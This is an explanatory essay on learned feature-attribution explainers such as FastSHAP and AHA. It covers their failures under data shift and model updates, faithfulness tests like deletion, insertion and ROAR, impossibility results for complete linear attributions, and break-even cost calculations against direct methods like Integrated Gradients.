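Direct methods have a related weakness. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain each class separately. Someone who asks why a scan might show a disease gets the evidence for that disease, which can make it seem more likely than the model's output implies. Showing the explanation alongside the predicted probability and the evidence for the main alternative should reduce this risk.

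### New kinds of input and updates to the target model

Jethani and colleagues state FastSHAP's guarantee of exact Shapley values only for inputs from the distribution that the explainer trained on. The loss doesn't constrain the explainer's output on other inputs. Suppose a clinic buys a new retinal camera whose pictures have a different colour balance, and the target model starts relying on the wrong part of the picture. IG would still describe what the model does with that picture, because it computes the scores from the model itself, and its completeness check would still work. The learned explainer might keep highlighting the areas that mattered in the old pictures. This example is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and how badly an explainer does will depend on the change.

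An update to the target model causes a similar problem even if the inputs stay the same. Most learned explainers receive only the input, so they return the old scores until someone retrains them. Suppose an update switches a model from one of two nearly identical height measurements to the other. An accuracy test shows nothing unusual, but the explainer keeps crediting the measurement the model no longer uses. If the completeness correction uses the new model's outputs, it hides the problem further by making the outdated scores add up to the right total.

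Replacing a model with one of a different type is especially risky. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models and found that models with equivalent predictions can have very different attributions, particularly when they are of different types, such as a tree ensemble and a linear model. When models of the same type shared the same training split, their attributions correlated perfectly. The check is still worth doing after ordinary retraining, because Caraker and colleagues found that many pairs of features swapped order between XGBoost models, even on a shared split.

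### Catching poor explanations as they occur

Testing an explainer before release gives its average error, but a user needs to know whether a single explanation is reliable. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) try to detect the poor explanations and use more computation on them. In one example, a language model had classified a lukewarm pizza review as negative. An accurate Shapley calculation highlighted the phrase "not amazing". The learned explainer did not highlight it, but their method recovered it.

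Two signals can warn that a learned explainer's scores may be inaccurate. *Deep uncertainty* is how much the scores for an input vary across 20 copies of the explainer trained with different random seeds. *Learned uncertainty* is the explainer's squared error as predicted by another network, which is trained using sampled Shapley values as the reference. The user chooses what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation, and the uncertainty threshold is then set on a separate calibration dataset.

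On four datasets, the signals separated better explanations from worse ones. When half of the inputs kept the fast explanation, the mean squared error for that half was below these limits:

| Dataset | Error over all inputs | Limit for the selected half |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 12 columns | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News sharing, 58 columns | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic texts | 0.032 | 0.007 |

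On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty was almost as good as sorting the explanations by their true error.

Flagged inputs get a blend of the learned scores $\hat a$ and freshly sampled Shapley values $\tilde a$:

$$a = \lambda \hat a + (1 - \lambda)\,\tilde a$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ that works best for each group. A blend can be more accurate than either of its parts if their errors are unrelated. With mean squared errors of 0.03 for the learned scores and 0.06 for the sampled ones, the best $\lambda$ is 2/3 and the blend's error is 0.02. On two of the datasets, the sampled values were less accurate than the learned ones, so switching to them increased the error, while the blend still reduced it. Flagging just 20% of inputs consistently improved the worst explanations. With 12 orders, a flagged text of 100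 tokens still needs about 1,200 passes, so flagging a fifth of such texts adds an average of 240 passes per text.

Each signal can miss some errors. Twenty explainers that learned from the same biased scores may all give the same wrong answer. Learned uncertainty uses a noisy reference, so it may also flag an input with a good explanation because the reference is noisy there. The threshold depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data. If the share of flagged inputs rises well above the chosen level, the inputs have probably changed. The experiments covered Shapley values for tables and short texts, so it isn't clear how well the approach would work for images or for an explainer that copies IG.

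### Checks in order

Someone who wants to rely on a learned explainer can work through these checks. Most need only a few hundred inputs.

1. Find out what the explainer would output if its training succeeded perfectly. If that is a surrogate-based Shapley value or a mask, it may be the wrong answer to the question, and more training won't help. Reject any design in which a predictor adapts to the explainer's selections.
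2. Compare the explainer with a direct method on inputs that it hasn't seen. For a copy of IG, run IG and keep doubling the steps until every score settles. For a Shapley explainer, run KernelSHAP until its scores stop changing, as Jethani and colleagues did to test FastSHAP, and use the same definition of a hidden feature. Look at wrong signs and at the worst cases as well as the average error.
3. Measure how far the raw scores are from the required total before applying any correction.
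4. Include a feature that the target model certainly ignores, such as a column of random numbers that the software discards before running the model. The explainer has to be trained with this column too. The scores that it gives the column show how large a score can be without meaning anything.
5. Train the explainer again with another seed. Don't interpret differences between features that are smaller than the differences between the two runs.
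6. If the explainer selects features, give its selections to an evaluator trained separately on random masks. Then keep the selected values, replace the others with values from similar inputs, and run the selector again. By the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived, a single case in which the probability of the original selection changes proves that the selector leaks. Liu and colleagues suggest a further test for text, which is to train an attacker to find fragments that push the predictor towards the wrong label. If meaningless fragments succeed, the predictor has learned a code.
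7. After release, repeat the comparison in step 2 on a random sample of recent inputs, and on inputs that look unusual or have high uncertainty. Repeat it after every update to the target model, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed, and withdraw the explainer until it passes.

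## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Comparing a learned explainer with IG measures how closely it copies IG, but not whether IG's scores reflect what the target model does. Satisfying the axioms doesn't establish this either, since many methods satisfy them but give different scores. Researchers have therefore developed experimental tests of faithfulness. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test therefore measures a stand-in for faithfulness, and different tests can lead to different conclusions.

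### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two most common tests. The deletion test removes features from the input in order of their scores, highest first, and runs the target model after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature hidden and reveals them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Each test's score is the output averaged over all the steps, so a good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Many studies report the insertion score minus the deletion score.

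In this example, the input is again the phrase "not very good", and the output is the probability of "negative", which is 0.7 for the full phrase and 0.5 with every word hidden. Shapley values rank the words in the order "not", "very", "good", but occlusion ranks "good" above "very".

| Order | Outputs as words go | Deletion score | Outputs as words return | Insertion score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
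| Shapley value | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.48 | | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Both rankings do much better than a random order, but the Shapley ranking scores better on the deletion test and the occlusion ranking scores better on the insertion test. Such contradictions also occur on real models. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a benchmark in which methods that did well on one test did poorly on the other. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), one reason is that sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps, which bring in more secondary evidence, score better on insertion.

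The main advantage of these tests is that they need no human annotation. But they use only how the scores rank the features, so they can't detect a wrong sign or a wrong total. For example, scores of 0.35, −0.05 and −0.10 get the same result as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

The scores also mean little unless they are compared with those of a random ranking. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced hidden features with random numbers and found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than a random ranking's.

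### What to put in place of a removed feature

Like IG, both tests need something to stand for missing information. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They tried replacing the removed pixels with black, an average colour, noise, shuffled pixels and other fillings. The methods' ranking changed so much between fillings that someone could choose a filling to favour a particular method.

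Even with a linear model, the way a test perturbs the features can change which one matters most. Take $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ matters more. IG with a baseline of zeros gives the same ranking. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, the output changes three times as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, which matches the ranking from the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove that IG, occlusion and RISE are all optimal for linear models when features are replaced with zeros, while under added noise the best order depends only on the gradient.

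The insertion test seemed more stable across 11 fillings, but this stability is misleading because the test starts from an image with no real content, and about 80% of its score came from images far from anything the classifier normally sees. The test therefore favors whichever method moves the image out of that region fastest. About 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images, which is a reason to rely more on deletion.

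None of the fillings both removed information well and kept the images familiar. With most of them, the classifier confidently named a class even when the filling covered the whole picture. Picard and colleagues propose using a filling generated to produce zero activation in the classifier's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but each model needs its own filling.

### Retraining and randomising the network

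If removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the network may have lost important information, or it may perform poorly because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to separate these explanations with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the label. In a check on artificial data where the first 75% of the features removed were uninformative, accuracy stayed level until the removal reached the informative ones.

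A small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. For the model that uses one of two identical height measurements, IG correctly gives that measurement all the credit. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other measurement and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. This happens because ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, rather than which inputs the original network used.

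ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, which was feasible only on the small images of CIFAR-10. IG did poorly there despite satisfying its axioms, while Grad-CAM did well. For the reason just given, this is weak evidence against IG as a description of the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, which may have helped Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse.

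Randomisation tests change the network and leave the input alone. Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. In both cases, the network lacks what it would have learned from the real labels, so its attributions should change. The methods they compared to edge detection failed this test.

If a method's attributions stay the same when the model's weights are randomised, that is good grounds for rejecting the method. A change in the attributions proves much less, since a method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would also produce one. Randomising the model's weights can't change the output of a learned explainer that receives only the input, so a fair test would train a new explainer on the randomised model and compare its maps with the original explainer's.

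### An explainer trained on the test

Schinagl and colleagues trained a learned explainer, called AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), directly on deletion and insertion scores. The difficulty is that both scores depend on sorting. A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training gets no signal. AHA replaces the strict order with a soft one:

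1. The explainer scores every pixel, and the software averages the scores within each cell of a grid.
2. It compares each cell's score $a_i$ with target values $p_j$ that fall evenly from 1, one for each place in the ranking. The weight for cell $i$ in place $j$ starts as $\exp(-(a_i - p_j)^2/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls the softness. During training, random noise also shifts these weights so that the explainer tries different orders.
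3. It rescales the rows and columns of this table of weights in turn until each adds up to 1. A cell can then be, for example, mostly in first place and partly in second.
4. It removes or reveals each cell in proportion to its weight in the top $k$ places, and runs the target model on the blended images for 16 values of $k$.
5. It adjusts the explainer to lower the soft deletion score and raise the soft insertion score.

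Suppose two cells have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the target values are 1 and 0.5, and $\tau = 1$. Without the noise, the higher-scoring cell gets a weight of 57% in first place and 43% in second, so the first deletion step removes 57% of that cell and 43% of the other. If the scores were ten times as far apart, the weights would be 95% and 5%. Half-removing every cell barely changes the output, so the explainer learns to separate important regions clearly.

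An explainer trained on single pixels could learn patterns that exploit the target model's weaknesses. To discourage this, Schinagl and colleagues vary the size and position of the grid and penalise isolated peaks. They trained the explainer on ImageNet's training images, about 1.3 million photographs, and evaluated it on 50,000 others. AHA can also take a few extra training steps, called refinement, on the image it is about to explain.

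The table gives results for ViT-B/16, an image classifier that processes patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The results are averages over black, grey and blurred fillings. TIS is a perturbation method that removes groups of patches. MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best deletion and insertion scores for each image. The last two columns come from a different test, which multiplies the image by the map so that low-scoring areas darken. They show the average drop in the output for the predicted class and how often that output rises.

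| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference | Average drop (lower is better) | Output rises (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 22.9% | 33.4% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 12.5% | 42.3% |

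AHA's good scores on deletion and insertion are unsurprising because it trained on them. The refined version even optimises a soft version of the test on the test image. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a method that works by zeroing features should in theory do best on a test that measures the effect of removing them. DeepFaith had the same advantage in its own paper's ranking.

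Training on the test doesn't fully explain AHA's lead over IG, because AHA also beats IG in the last two columns, which it didn't train on. Those columns depend on the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. AHA loses its lead over TIS in these columns, where TIS beats even the refined version. MDA optimises its deletion and insertion scores for every image, yet it has by far the worst results in the last two columns, so a method can do well on deletion and insertion but very badly on other measures.

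Schinagl and colleagues reply to the worry about circularity with further metrics, measured on 5,000 images:

- ROAD fills the gaps with a noisy blend of nearby pixels, so that the shape of the gap gives less away. AHA scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498.
- MAS takes the sizes of the scores into account. MDA scored 0.497, AHA 0.471 and TIS 0.230.

These results make it unlikely that AHA only learned quirks of its training objective. However, both metrics closely resemble that objective because they also remove and reveal regions in order of importance. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also found the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as in ROAR. These comparisons don't include IG.

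AHA's maps match the outlines of objects almost as well as MDA's and better than TIS's, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because a classifier may use the background. AHA's explainer is also built on DINOv3, a large vision model that Schinagl and colleagues kept frozen during training. Some of the match may therefore reflect what DINOv3 learned about objects instead of what the classifier used.

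Surprisingly, an explainer can score well on a model it wasn't trained for. Schinagl and colleagues used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, a related classifier with larger patches, to explain ViT-B/16. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. MDA scored only 0.624, even though it ran its search on ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that classifiers that get an image right tend to rely on similar parts of the object. That is plausible, but it also means that an explainer can do well on this test mainly by locating objects, without any information about the particular model.

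Planting a shortcut is a better and more direct test than computing another deletion score, because the experimenters know what the network learned. Schinagl and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier further on images in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle. The copy's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, missed the circle and highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It gradually highlighted the circle over up to five refinement steps on the altered classifier. The paper shows this on example images and gives no detection rate. The experiment also shows how an explainer can miss a new shortcut after its target model is updated.

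### Comparing explanations with random words

For language models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built the random comparison into the test itself. Their framework, described in *ICE*, keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes or replaces the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

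Here $s$ is the model's output for its original prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the explanation has a higher retention than 46 of these sets, its *win rate* is 92%.

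Basu and Chakraborty tested gradient-based and attention-based attributions on seven language models and four English tasks, for a total of 56 settings. Attention is how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the text. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 settings, so the explanation usually did worse than random tokens there. Fourteen of these settings used gradient attributions, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

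Nine of the 18 have win rates between 45% and 50%, which is better described as no better than chance. The other nine are clearly worse, with win rates as low as 29.5%. Gradients also produced the best result, 97.2% for a Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The results vary too much to support a general verdict on gradient methods, so anyone who wants to use one should test it on their own model and task. The label "gradient" covers many methods, so the figures shouldn't be read as scores for IG.

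The results also depend on how the test hides the other tokens. For another Llama model, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little natural text. A conclusion is more convincing when both procedures support it.

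Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that people find sensible are more faithful. For three models, they correlated the win rate with the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for each model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed correlations below roughly 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely on this task. Sun reports a tension between faithfulness and agreement with annotators, especially for explanations that link pairs of phrases. Agreement with people may help a user understand an explanation, but it's a poor substitute for a faithfulness test.

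### Inputs that the model never trained on

All tests that remove features without retraining share a problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that removing a token is a valid intervention only if the model trained on inputs with tokens missing in that way. Otherwise, the output shows how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs, and the change in output may have little to do with the token's role in the original text. The paper considers an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and uses only valid ones.

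Steerling-8B's developer trained the language model on text with random words masked, so a masked word is a familiar input for it. The company is presenting a product that meets its own condition, but the argument doesn't depend on that. EVAL-X, which trains on randomly masked images, and FastSHAP's surrogate model are based on similar reasoning. In both cases, though, only the additional network is trained to handle masked inputs well, and the target model may still react to them strangely.

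I would not go as far as "valid only if trained", and a weaker version is enough.

 

Training on masks doesn't make every masked input familiar, because random masking rarely hides exactly the most informative words and leaves the rest, as a deletion test does. But a model may perform well on inputs with gaps it never trained on. Basu and Chakraborty defend testing a model as it is, because fine-tuning it on altered inputs would produce a different model from the one in use. They also compare against deleting random words, which removes part of the problem, since those texts are unfamiliar too. Some of the problem remains, because one set of gaps may disturb the model more than another of the same size.

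An attribution may not predict the effect of an intervention, even a valid one. In the bicycle example, IG assigns the wheels an attribution of zero, which would fail to predict the effect of removing them even if the model had trained on every combination of missing parts.

### What complete and linear methods can't tell us

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of mismatch is very general. They consider someone who uses an attribution to learn how the model would respond to small changes in one feature of the current input. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the score, or a developer might ask whether changing a watermark would affect a diagnosis.

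The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the list of axioms: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further conditions:

- The baseline has to include values of the feature outside the range of changes that the question is about. A black image or the training data usually meets this condition.
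- The set of possible models has to be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

A small example shows how the proof works. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 in both cases. But near the input, $f$ rises with a slope of 1 and $g$ falls with a slope of −1. If $x$ is income, a small raise helps the applicant under $f$ and hurts them under $g$, so no one can determine from the score alone whether a raise would help.

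The general proof does the same for any pair of behaviours. It fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then changes the function further away so that the output at the baseline gives the required score. With many features, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. The same construction also gives models that behave identically near the input but have completely different scores.

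Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output falls as the feature rises. By the theorem, the hit rate they can guarantee across all models is no higher than the false-alarm rate they must allow for, which is no better than tossing a coin. The plain gradient does better at this task if the changes to the feature are small enough, because it measures the slope at the input and doesn't use the baseline.

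These mistakes occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival results. Neither completeness nor linearity supports that inference.

### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that any way of reading the scores will fail for some pair of models, but training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this concern with a result about averages and with experiments.

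The result about averages uses the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. According to the proposition, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. The proposition needs another condition, such as baseline values that average zero, because with $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. So even in this simple family, whether the attribution is misleading depends on the choice of baseline.

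The experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They altered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

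These results show that the problem also occurs in networks that weren't specially constructed, but some of the failure comes from how the scores are interpreted. The experiment uses a high positive score as a sign that raising the feature will raise the output. That fails even for $F = 2x$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of −1, where the output rises with $x$ but IG gives −2 because the feature is below its baseline. Dividing the score by $x_i - x_i'$ would give the average slope, which is 2. This probably helps explain why IG did worse with a baseline of zeros (each column's average) than with each column's minimum, which no feature can fall below. The theorem rules out a guarantee for any interpretation of the scores, but the experiment doesn't show how well a better interpretation would do on ordinary networks. The experiments also used only 20 steps for IG and treated single pixels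 as the features of an image, although a small change to one pixel may hardly affect the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together. This would suit the phrase "not very good", where no separate scores for "not" and "good" can predict the effect of removing both. However, someone or something still has to choose the groups.

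### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer before choosing a method. Running the model on a few altered inputs answers many such questions without an attribution.

| Question | What to do |
|---|---|
| Would a higher income raise this applicant's score? | Raise the income by realistic amounts and run the model |
| Does the watermark affect this diagnosis? | Run the model on the picture with and without it |
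| Would the review still count as negative without "not"? | Delete or replace the word in several ways and compare the outputs |
| How much of the gap between this premium and the average premium belongs to each feature? | Use IG or the Shapley value, after choosing a rule for sharing |

Running the model can answer the first three questions, because they are about what it would output. The last question is about how to divide an amount, and running the model again cannot show which division is right.

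Testing a single feature directly takes few runs of the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Each random test then has at least a 20% chance of detecting a change, and 11 tests detect one more than 90% of the time. If the output never changes, the tests never falsely detect one. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing all combinations of changes to ten features with the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs. This number grows exponentially with the number of features.

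An attribution is still useful for choosing what to test directly, because nobody can try every combination of tokens in a 2,000-token prompt. IG can rank all the tokens, and a few direct tests can then show whether the highest-ranked ones affect the output. Some low-ranked tokens are worth testing too.

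## Working out when training an explainer pays

Suppose training a learned explainer takes time $T$, a direct method takes $c_d$ per explanation, and the trained explainer takes $c_e$. For $N$ explanations, the direct method takes $Nc_d$ and the learned explainer takes $T + Nc_e$. The two totals are equal at the break-even number:

$$N^* = \frac{T}{c_d - c_e}$$

With fewer than $N^*$ explanations, the direct method takes less time overall. If $c_e$ is not smaller than $c_d$, training never saves time. If $c_e$ is much smaller than $c_d$, $N^*$ is roughly $T/c_d$, the number of explanations the direct method could finish while the explainer trains.

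The formula needs measured times because pass counts can be a poor guide to running time. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) timed several methods and reported the results as multiples of the time one forward pass takes. IG with 32 forward and backward passes took as long as about 91 forward passes. Occlusion used 56 to 168 forward passes but took only as long as about 46, probably because a graphics processor runs many of them together.

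### FastSHAP and AHA

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and several direct methods on one V100 graphics processor. Training FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 146.49 minutes for Imagenette. After that, it explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. On CIFAR-10, IG took 0.91 minutes for 1,000 images, so the break-even number is

$$\frac{693.57}{0.91 - 0.04} \approx 797 \text{ thousand images}$$

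The other break-even numbers follow in the same way. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks.

| Direct method | CIFAR-10, minutes per 1,000 | CIFAR-10, break-even | Imagenette, minutes per 1,000 | Imagenette, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 453.69 | 1,500 | 1,089.50 | 134 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.39 | 130,000 | 6.01 | 25,000 |
| IG | 0.91 | 797,000 | 0.92 | 166,000 |
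| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 2,000,000 | 0.30 | 563,000 |

Whether training an explainer saves time therefore depends mostly on which direct method the explainer would replace. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images. KernelSHAP would need about 19 days to explain them all, so training for half a day is clearly worth it. IG would need 55 minutes, which is less time than the training takes.

These times come from old hardware, but a faster processor doesn't change the break-even number if it speeds up training and explanation equally. The number of IG steps matters more. If an accurate result takes four times as many steps as the software's default, IG takes about four times as long and the break-even number for CIFAR-10 falls to about 193,000.

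The size of the training set also affects the break-even number. CIFAR-10 has about five times as many training images as Imagenette, and training on it took nearly five times as long. Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP still beat most other methods when trained on a quarter of Imagenette's training images, and remained competitive with a tenth. They don't report how long training took on these smaller sets. If training time falls in proportion to the number of images, using a quarter of them would lower the break-even number against IG to about 42,000.

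AHA, the explainer that trains on deletion and insertion scores, gives a more recent comparison. Schinagl and colleagues trained it for about 4.5 hours on four RTX 6000 processors. On a single RTX 4090, it took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 0.251 for IG. They report break-even numbers for three slower methods, MDA, TIS and ViT-CX (which scores image patches by their effect on the output), but not for IG. Their times imply that AHA saves 0.235 seconds per image over IG, so it would make up its roughly 16,200 seconds of training after about 69,000 images.

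| Direct method | Seconds per image | Break-even by elapsed time | Break-even by GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | 77,000 |
| IG (calculated from the paper's times) | 0.251 | 69,000 | 276,000 |

The last column multiplies the training time by four because training used four GPUs. GPU time is usually the fairer comparison, since anyone with four GPUs could also run IG on all four. It is still approximate, because training and explanation ran on different GPU models. Elapsed time is the right measure for someone who has idle GPUs and only cares about the wait.

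Schinagl and colleagues also trained AHA with 8 perturbation steps per image instead of 16. This cut training to about two hours with only a small loss of quality, and it would lower the break-even point with IG, measured in elapsed time, to about 31,000 images. AHA never saves time compared with Grad-CAM, which took 0.014 seconds per image, so the reason to prefer AHA over Grad-CAM would be the quality of its explanations.

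### Counting the training scores

An explainer that copies a direct method needs that method's scores for its training inputs, and producing them can take longer than training the network. Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that the expensive methods quickly outweigh the additional training costs. The training times they give in support, of up to seven hours, leave out the time spent producing the training scores, which they report separately. Including it changes the break-even numbers a lot:

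| Target model and method copied | Producing the scores | Training the explainer | Break-even, training only | Break-even, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IG | 6.4 hours | under 4 hours | 14,000 | 36,000 |
| RoBERTa, IG | over 31 hours | under 2.25 hours | 7,800 | 115,000 |
| ELECTRA, Shapley sampling | over 126 hours | under 1 hour | 450 | 57,000 |
| XLNet, Shapley sampling | over 600 hours | under 7 hours | 1,400 | 126,000 |

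The break-even numbers, calculated from the paper's run times, are approximate because some rows combine times from different processors and the direct methods ran on one text at a time. Batching would make the direct methods faster and raise the numbers in the "training only" column.

The jump occurs because the direct method must first compute the explanations that the explainer learns from. If there are 100,000 of them, the break-even number is at least 100,000, unless the training scores come from a version of the method that needs less compute or the training inputs needed explaining anyway.

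For BERT, six steps of IG came closer to the 20-step scores than the explainer did, so anyone who would accept the explainer's accuracy could use six-step IG instead. Compared with six-step IG, the explainer's break-even number rises from 36,000 to about 125,000, if IG's running time is proportional to the number of steps.

Training an explainer on noisy scores that take little computation can make the break-even number very small. When Covert and colleagues gave such an explainer the same total computation as KernelSHAP, training took only 7.5% of it, and the explainer was more accurate even for a dataset of 250 images. The training images were the ones that needed explaining, so no computation went to explaining other images. They describe training as a final step that removes noise with little extra computation, and found that it helped however many samples they had already used. The comparison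 was with KernelSHAP, so it doesn't show that training is worthwhile compared with IG on such small datasets.

### Retraining when the target model changes

The break-even number applies to one version of the target model. If the owner updates the model every week and retrains the explainer each time, the explainer has to produce that many explanations every week to break even. For AHA compared with IG, that means about 10,000 explanations a day when measured by elapsed time, or 39,000 when measured by GPU time.

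Starting from the old explainer may shorten the retraining, but even a refined old explainer isn't always an adequate replacement for one trained for the new model. When Schinagl and colleagues used their ViT-B/32 explainer on ViT-B/16, three refinement steps per image raised its insertion score minus its deletion score from 0.650 to 0.739, above that of the unrefined explainer trained for ViT-B/16. But on MAS, a measure that the refinement doesn't optimise, its score rose only from 0.417 to 0.427, while the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 scored 0.471. When they used the ViT-B/16 explainer on ViT-B/32, refinement closed the gap on both measures.

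*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid training a new explainer for each model. The method trains two copies of an image classifier on one dataset, one only to classify and the other also to output a score for each patch. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives an "explainability vector". Adding a scaled version of this vector to the weights of a classifier for another dataset lets that classifier output scores without further training. All the models must have started from the same pretrained network.

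On ten datasets, modifying a large classifier in this way lowered its average accuracy from 94.0% to 92.8%. The rank correlation between its scores and those of Grad-CAM was 0.117, close to the 0.123 that Yoshikawa and colleagues got by training on Grad-CAM scores for each dataset, but both are very low. In a separate experiment with 56 pairs of datasets, the explanations improved for every pair, and 55 pairs kept at least 90% of the original accuracy. The exception, a transfer from handwritten digits to types of car, kept 79%.

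The method changes the target model, so it's a poor fit for a model that has already passed a safety review. The owner would have to review the modified model again.

### Data, engineering and checks

A model's owner usually has suitable inputs for training an explainer, but an outside auditor may not. Schinagl and colleagues list this as a limitation for proprietary models and suggest refinement on each image as a partial remedy.

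Building an explainer can easily cost more in developer time than in computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor costs $2 an hour and a developer takes one week to build the explainer, at $4,000. The 18 GPU-hours of training then cost $36. AHA saves 0.235 seconds per image compared with IG, which is worth about $0.00013, so it would take about 31 million images to recover the cost of the developer's week. Compared with MDA, the saving is much larger, and about 530,000 images would be enough. Using a published explainer for the same target model would avoid most of this cost.

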